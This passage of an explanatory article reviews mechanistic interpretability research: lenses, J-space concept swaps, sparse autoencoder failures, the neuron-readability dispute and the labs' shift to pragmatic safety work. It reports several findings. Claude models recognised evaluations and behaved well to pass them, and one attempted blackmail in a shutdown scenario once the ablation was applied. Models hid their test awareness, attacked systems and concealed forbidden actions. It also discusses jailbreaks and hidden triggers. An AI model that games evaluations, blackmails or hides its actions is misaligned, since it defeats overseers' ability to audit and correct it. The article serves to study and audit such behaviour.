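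On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with a similar loss. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody could build a leading model this way. A clear circuit in a sparse model is also no evidence that an ordinary model uses the same one. OpenAI began to address this by training connections between a sparse model and an existing dense one, so that changing an interpretable part of the sparse model has a corresponding effect in the dense model.

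### Turning activations into words

Interpreting millions of features takes a lot of work. Lenses avoid most of it by translating an activation vector directly into tokens. The oldest, the logit lens (2020), decodes a vector from an earlier layer as if it came from the final layer. This works fairly well near the end of a model. In earlier layers, the same concept may have a different direction than it does in the final layer, and the resulting tokens often make no sense.

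*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) tried to correct this by adding a table for each layer, trained so that the decoded words match the model's final prediction. This gives better predictions but can hide the intermediate steps. If a vector represents France and the model is about to answer "Paris", the training rewards the lens for producing "Paris" rather than "France".

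Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. They asked how a very small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, at the same position and at all later ones. The answer is a table of slopes called a Jacobian, which they averaged over positions and 1,000 texts:

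J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t  for t′ ≥ t

To read a vector h, they multiply it by this table and decode the result as usual:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

When J_ℓ is the identity, which leaves h unchanged, the Jacobian lens reduces to the logit lens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that J_ℓ comes from the model's own derivatives, whereas the tuned lens is fitted to a decoding objective.

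The average matters because any one text has its own use for a concept. Suppose that a small push in some direction changes the scores of two words as follows:

| Text | Change in "France" | Change in "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about capitals | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A question about languages | 0.3 | 0 |
| A recipe | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the first text alone, the direction would appear to mean "Paris". Over all three, "France" comes first.

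When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

### Swapping one concept for another

These readings could have the same weakness as a probe, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed the model's activations. Each token has a lens vector, the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token. They measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors an activation contained, then swapped the two amounts, so that 4 and 0.5, for example, would become 0.5 and 4. They left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then answered 6, the number of legs an ant has, instead of 8.

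On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept for a random one from the same category produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This could be because the "ant" vector already contains some of the direction for "6". To check, the researchers swapped the answers directly and found that this took effect later than swapping the intermediate concept, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

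They also tested whether one representation serves several purposes. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed Sonnet's answers about the capital, the language and the continent together. Of 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the right new answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Countries worked best and numbers worst, possibly because the model does not represent small numbers along the directions of their tokens.

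A typical activation is close to a sum of about 25 lens vectors plus a large remainder. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of all such sums, without the remainder, the J-space. The name is a little misleading because the J-space is not a separate compartment of the residual stream. There are more lens vectors than dimensions, so without a limit on their number, they could add up to almost any activation. The part of activations within the J-space accounts for less than 10% of their variation.

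To test whether this small part matters more than the rest, the researchers derived a vector for each concept without using the lens, split each vector in two, and repeated the swaps with each part. In the first task, the model picked something from a category, such as a sport, and named it. The score is how often the replacement was among the model's five most probable words. In the second task, the answer that fit the replacement had to be the most probable word.

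| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector in the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance in the first task and roughly 10 to 15% in the second. So most of what a probe would detect had little effect on these answers.

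### What the model does without these words

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many separate processes at once. They take no position on whether the models experience anything. The comparison led to a useful test, because the theory holds that routine processing bypasses the workspace.

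The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, then swapped the name of the language in its activations. With "Spanish" changed to "French", the model said the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so the researchers could not have told from its presence alone which tasks depended on it.

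Removing the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, over a wide range of layers, cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. It hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions or on classifying reviews. Accuracy on school math problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes how the lens might help audit models. In one staged test, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and has the means to blackmail him. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Sonnet attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the vectors for such words. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising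 the test. Removing the vectors also cut the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested, from 71% to 3%. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, raises the simpler possibility that removing the vectors stopped the model from writing the words, and that the missing text then changed its decision.

The lens can identify only concepts that have their own token, so "prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that a model reads, appears as two separate words. The lens can also list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers hold no such concepts or the lens fails to find them.

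### Attempts to repeat the findings

Nanda, who led the study of addition on a circle, also tested the lens with two colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the results on text in several languages and on misspelled words, and found a weak effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic experiments did not work, which Nanda thought might be due to mistakes in the setup or to a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the answer always worked better. The case for an intermediate step depends on the intermediate swap working better in the earlier layers. Nanda suspected that their questions were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. He was still persuaded that models store intermediate results in this way.

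Smaller, less formal replications have had mixed results. *JLence*, one person's reproduction on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with up to 9 billion parameters, reproduced five of six main findings. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Its author, a self-described beginner, computed the slopes from at most 150 passages, though Nanda notes that even 10 are nearly enough. The choice of test probably matters more than the number of passages. The test measured how well each lens recovered the tokens the model was about to produce, which the logit lens does well, rather than whether it revealed unspoken steps. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

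In *J-space, open models*, Elie found similar blocks of layers in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. In passages of 128 tokens, a push to the middle layers seemed to keep affecting the output with almost no loss of strength. In passages of 4,096 tokens, the effect faded steadily, so the layers may not hold a concept for as long as the word "workspace" suggests. An AI agent ran nearly all of these experiments, with little supervision from anyone who knows the field.

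### Is the result a consequence of training?

Some of the findings are to be expected in a language model. Training rewards it for preparing words that it will need later, and the lens selects directions by their effect on later words. Gurnee and colleagues accept that some link between what their method finds and what the model can report is almost inevitable. The blogger thezvi, in *No Space Like J-Space*, adds that a workspace is unsurprising in a system that learns by predicting what people write, since people have one. Nanda expects something similar from the architecture, because a model that works in several steps has to store the intermediate results in the residual stream, and it is efficient to give each concept one direction that many later parts can read.

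Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, stress instead in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that nothing in the training explicitly promotes a workspace. They think it appears because it is useful for flexible planning. This is compatible with the objection, because next-token prediction can make a workspace useful without rewarding it directly.

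The objection makes it less surprising to find words in the middle layers, but we can't use it to predict which computations will depend on them. For example, next-token prediction gives no reason to expect that a swap will change a model's answer about a Spanish passage but not its continuation of the same passage. The objection is stronger against the idea that models reason mainly in words, because a method that looks only for directions tied to single tokens can't find any other kind. The swaps that favoured those directions also mostly used concepts with one-word names, such as countries, animals and sports.

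## How much of a model's behaviour has been explained

Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside Claude changes its answer about the number of legs, but whether this explains the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. Barez and colleagues note that the field's standards are still evolving and propose a common framework for judging claims about a model's internals.

### Four things an explanation can offer

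An explanation can describe which parts of the model take part in a computation and what they pass to each other. It can predict how the model will behave on untested inputs. It can let researchers change one behaviour without disturbing the rest. It can also cover the whole model, although most studies cover a single task.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. A scaling law predicts a model's loss without describing any of its computations. Adding a function vector makes a model produce antonyms, although nobody has described how the later layers turn the vector into the right word. The table compares four of the best-studied cases.

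| Model and task | Description | Prediction | Precise change | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, addition with remainders | all the main steps | formulas can replace 433 of 512 neurons with little effect | removing five frequencies destroys the ability | nearly the whole model |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 26 heads, but no feed-forward layers | more errors when both names occur twice | hard, because backup heads take over | one type of sentence |
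| Claude 3.5 Haiku, capital of a state | the main path, with gaps | little tested | replacing Texas with California gives "Sacramento" | satisfying graphs for about a quarter of prompts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, two-step questions | the intermediate concept | little tested | 70% of swaps give the matching answer | less than 10% of the variation in activations |

Only the one-layer model comes close on all four, and it only adds two numbers below 113. For commercial models, researchers have described parts of the computation behind particular answers and changed some of those answers. Nobody seems able to predict any widely used model's behaviour from its circuits across a broad range of inputs.

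A change to a model can also be less precise than it looks. "Unlearning" methods train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, but the model may still contain that knowledge even when a low score on questions about it suggests that the method worked. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of models before and after unlearning on cybersecurity questions. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

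### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour perfectly and still not be the only one that does. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1. It should give a number above 0.25 if exactly one input is 1, and a lower number otherwise. It has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, a + b),  h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

h₃ = max(0, a − b),  h₄ = max(0, b − a)

output = ½h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

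For a = 1 and b = 0, the output is ½ + ½ = 1. For a = b = 1, it is 1 − 1 = 0. If a researcher removes h₃ and h₄, the output is 0.5 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, so the network is still right every time. She could conclude that it counts the ones and cancels the result if there are two. A colleague who removes h₁ and h₂ instead is left with a circuit that shares no neurons with the first but gives exactly the same outputs. The colleague could conclude that the network checks whether either input is larger than the other.

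Méloux, Maniu and colleagues showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that this is a general problem. They trained networks on simple logical functions like this one, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. When they looked for a circuit first and then interpreted it, they found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and looked for activations that matched it, they found several algorithms that matched the same network.

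Stricter tests can rule out some of the candidates. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used on the indirect-object circuit would expose both mistakes in the example above. Removing h₁ and h₂ leaves nothing of the first researcher's circuit, but the whole network still works without them. But researchers cannot run this test on every set of parts in a large model, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest that large models also have more than one way to reach an answer.

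Méloux and colleagues leave open whether explanations have to be unique. An engineer who wants to predict or control a model could accept any explanation that lets her do so. Someone who wants to know why the model gave an answer has a harder problem, because the two circuits in the example imply different reasons for the same output.

### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders, which it had worked on for much of 2024. The team had trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on kinds of request absent from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations did almost perfectly. A probe limited to about 20 of an autoencoder's features fitted the training examples but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training autoencoders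 on chat text closed only about half of the gap.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues recall that they expected a classifier built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but found the opposite. They also report poor results on unlearning. On AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines. Chris Potts of Stanford University mentions this result in his blog post *Methodological disaster zone*.

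One likely reason is that the autoencoders lose information. DeepMind's team also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations, and these did worse on new kinds of request than probes trained on the original activations. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a model with one layer's activations replaced by an autoencoder's reconstruction usually predicts text no better than a model trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation.

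Such damage can look small when measured as a percentage rise in loss. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a well-balanced model trained with GPT-3's compute has a loss of 1.99, and one trained with a tenth of that compute has a loss of 2.08. A rise of less than 5% can therefore be equivalent to losing nine-tenths of the training compute. Bushnaq's estimate applies to the autoencoders of 2024. The damage may get worse with each additional layer that is reconstructed.

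The harmful-intent task also put autoencoders at a disadvantage, because the researchers had labelled examples of what they wanted to detect, which is all that an ordinary probe needs. DeepMind's team still considers autoencoders, which need no labels, useful for discovering unexpected things in a model.

### Rewording a sentence

If features describe what a sentence means to a model, a small change in wording should leave most of them active. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five families of open models with up to about 2 billion parameters. They listed the 20 most active features for a sentence, reworded the sentence, and listed the top 20 again. Their measure of overlap was

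J = features on both lists / features on either list

If 15 features are on both lists, the lists contain 25 different features, and J is 15/25, or 0.6. The table shows J averaged over layers. The middle column is for text in which all the content words before the examined position were replaced, and the last column is for sentences rephrased by a language model.

| Model | Method | One synonym | Many synonyms | Full rephrasing |
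|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In one example, a small rewording of a sentence about growing a pathogen changed its main features to ones for workplace culture. An auditor who relied on those features would have let a dangerous request through.

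These scores come from attacks, so they show how far the overlap can fall, not how far it falls with a typical rewording. The paper's largest falls, 73% and 95%, were in the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder, and other combinations were considerably more stable. A dictionary synonym may also fit badly in a given sentence, in which case the features should change.

Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that the model itself may respond differently to the new wording. Its next-token prediction changed in 21% of the cases with a single synonym. An autoencoder that kept the same features active in those cases could be missing a real change in the model's computation.

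To separate the two problems, they also measured how far an autoencoder's or transcoder's output can be from what the model computes. At each layer of GPT-2, they defined a region containing the activations for the reworded sentences, then used a program to prove an upper limit on the error anywhere in that region. The errors were larger in later layers, arguably too large for a meaningful interpretation.

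They then retrained an autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 to keep this error small. The proven limit fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to 13.9. But they could still guarantee only that 2 or 3 of the top 20 features would survive a rewording. Since the new autoencoder followed the model much more closely, they think much of the remaining instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself. A list of features can therefore be unstable because it accurately describes an unstable model, but that doesn't make the list more useful to an auditor.

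### The dispute over readable neurons

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because they believed most single neurons were unreadable mixtures. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and had helped to establish the older view while at OpenAI.

Much of that view came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the model's size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of those neurons were now easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had one neuron for cars in general where the larger ones had several for particular kinds of car. If superposition were why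 neurons had been hard to interpret, the smaller networks should instead have combined unrelated things in the same neuron.

He has another explanation for the famous neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects a V shape that the two share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. He calls the usual pattern "recursive generalization". In a language model, for example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the neuron's final state could easily take it for an arbitrary mixture.

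Gated feed-forward layers such as SwiGLU allow negative activations, so for modern language models Cammarata counts the two signs of a neuron's activation separately and calls each a "pole". If a neuron's output weights are (0, 3), an activation of 2 adds (0, 6) to the residual stream and an activation of −2 adds (0, −6), so the two poles can do different jobs. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

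The 90% figure depends on how narrowly one defines a job and whether one counts weak activations. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, which could count as one job or several. Cammarata treats the figure as a rough indication and says the reasons things share a neuron matter more.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, found something similar by looking at what neurons write. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on questions about two unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually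 had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

The replies were less enthusiastic. *Media Monitor* reports that Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

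Hilton could be right even if Cammarata's percentages are correct, because the two describe different things. A label for every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together to produce an answer, just as a list of a program's variables doesn't explain how the program works. The attention heads would need explaining too.

The number of neurons at work on each token is also large. Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of a mixture-of-experts model, about 8%, and the loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about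 286,000. A person reading one neuron label a second for eight hours a day would need about ten days to read the labels for a single token in the largest model.

Other families showed smaller increases, from 1.4-fold in Granite to 6.1-fold in Qwen3, over narrower ranges of size. The group also noticed that Goodfire had left one expert, which processes every token, out of the pruning. With that expert counted, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. For the GPT-3-sized budget above, a 2.9% rise in the loss corresponds to training with only about a fifth of the computation.

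None of this refutes the claim that most neurons have one main function, which inneratom-ai plans to test next. Cammarata's approach also has an advantage that his critics' figures don't affect. It has no reconstruction error of the kind that Bushnaq, Ladner and Althoff measured, because a neuron's activation is part of the model's own computation.

A better test of labels would be whether researchers can use them to predict what a model does. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites Goodfire's paper as reporting that automatically written labels can predict when neurons fire. Predicting the model's answer would also require knowing how its parts combine. For safety, the predictions would have to work on unusual prompts, where a neuron might respond in ways that its label does not mention.

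### Why two laboratories changed their aims

By the time of this dispute, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up full reverse-engineering as its main goal. In December 2025 it announced that it was turning to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and using whatever methods solve them. Its leader, Nanda, had once hoped for much more, but in an interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described the field's most ambitious vision as probably dead.

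The team's reasons came partly from its own experience with sparse autoencoders. It had judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be or what a better score implied about the usefulness of the features. After the first six months, the team felt it had learned little about whether autoencoders could give a readable account of any activation. It now recommends that every project include a "proxy task", a measurable task where success would be real evidence of progress towards the final goal. It also tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develops new ones only if those fail.

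The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's standard tests found misaligned behaviour in a suspiciously low 0% of cases. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represented this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without knowing how the model recognises a test or how it chooses its actions. Subtracting a vector may have other effects, so the rate in real use may not be 8%, but the increase showed that the 0% was misleading.

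Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

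Lindsey's reasons are more about new needs than failed methods. Monitoring activations becomes more urgent as models write out less of their reasoning. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things, and they can't wait for a complete theory of the model.

Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation vector in words, another learns to rebuild the vector from the description, and both receive a higher reward for a more accurate reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe using them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases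 where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and other methods supported these findings.

However, the training doesn't reward the descriptions for being true, so a description could contain false details as long as the second model can still rebuild the vector from it. Such a tool may be useful to an auditor who checks its suggestions in other ways, but it doesn't describe a computation the way a circuit does.

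### The case for continuing towards full explanation

The usual argument for explaining a model fully is that partial methods cannot provide guarantees. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, yet users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around this training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out that people can discover a jailbreak only by trying it. If developers could look inside a model, they might block all jailbreaks systematically and identify its dangerous knowledge. He also thinks that opacity keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical uses, because nobody can set firm limits on what a model will do.

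Other critics of the pragmatic turn worry about how it selects research. A method that looks inside a model takes more effort than one that doesn't, but a proxy task compares the two only by their results. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the methods that survive this comparison need not be the ones that produce understanding, and that natural language autoencoders may fail on both understanding and results. It recommends that researchers commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measured result.

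A commenter on DeepMind's announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful, so researchers who insist on a practical route to success within ten years may miss the most important discoveries. The post itself addresses this kind of worry. It allows for curiosity-driven projects, provided that researchers eventually check the results on a practical task, and accepts that more ambitious goals might succeed with enough time and investment.

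The two sides disagree partly about whether understanding accumulates. If each explained circuit makes the next one easier to explain, ten years of slow work could lead to a complete account of a model. Induction heads are encouraging because they occur in many models and helped researchers understand the indirect-object circuit. Ladner and Althoff's results are less encouraging, because even the most active features may not carry over from a sentence to its paraphrase. New models also arrive within months, and an explanation of one model's weights may not apply to the next.

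### Where testing may be enough

Many uses of a model don't require an explanation of its behaviour. Someone who needs a translation program wants to know how good its translations are, and a test on the right kind of text measures that directly. Tests take little work to run, they can be used on closed models, and their results don't depend on which of several possible circuits is chosen. Even when the aim is safety, simple tools often do well. In Shone and Dunlap's experiments, interpretable neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

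Testing can also give a numerical limit on the failure rate. If a model failed once in a thousand requests, it would pass 3,000 independent tests in a row only about 5% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A developer whose model passes all 3,000 can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. That may be good enough for a homework assistant, but at a rate just under one in a thousand, a system that handles 10 million requests a day would still fail nearly 10,000 times a day.

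This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. The first assumption fails if the model has a hidden trigger that the tests leave out, such as the year 2024 in Barez and colleagues' example. The second failed when Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. More tests of the same kind would not have helped in either case. Barez and colleagues therefore regard mechanistic interpretability as one method among many and discuss how to combine it with behavioural tests. They also warn that a partial or incorrect explanation can create false confidence. An auditor who understands a quarter of a model's computation could easily miss a hidden trigger in the rest.
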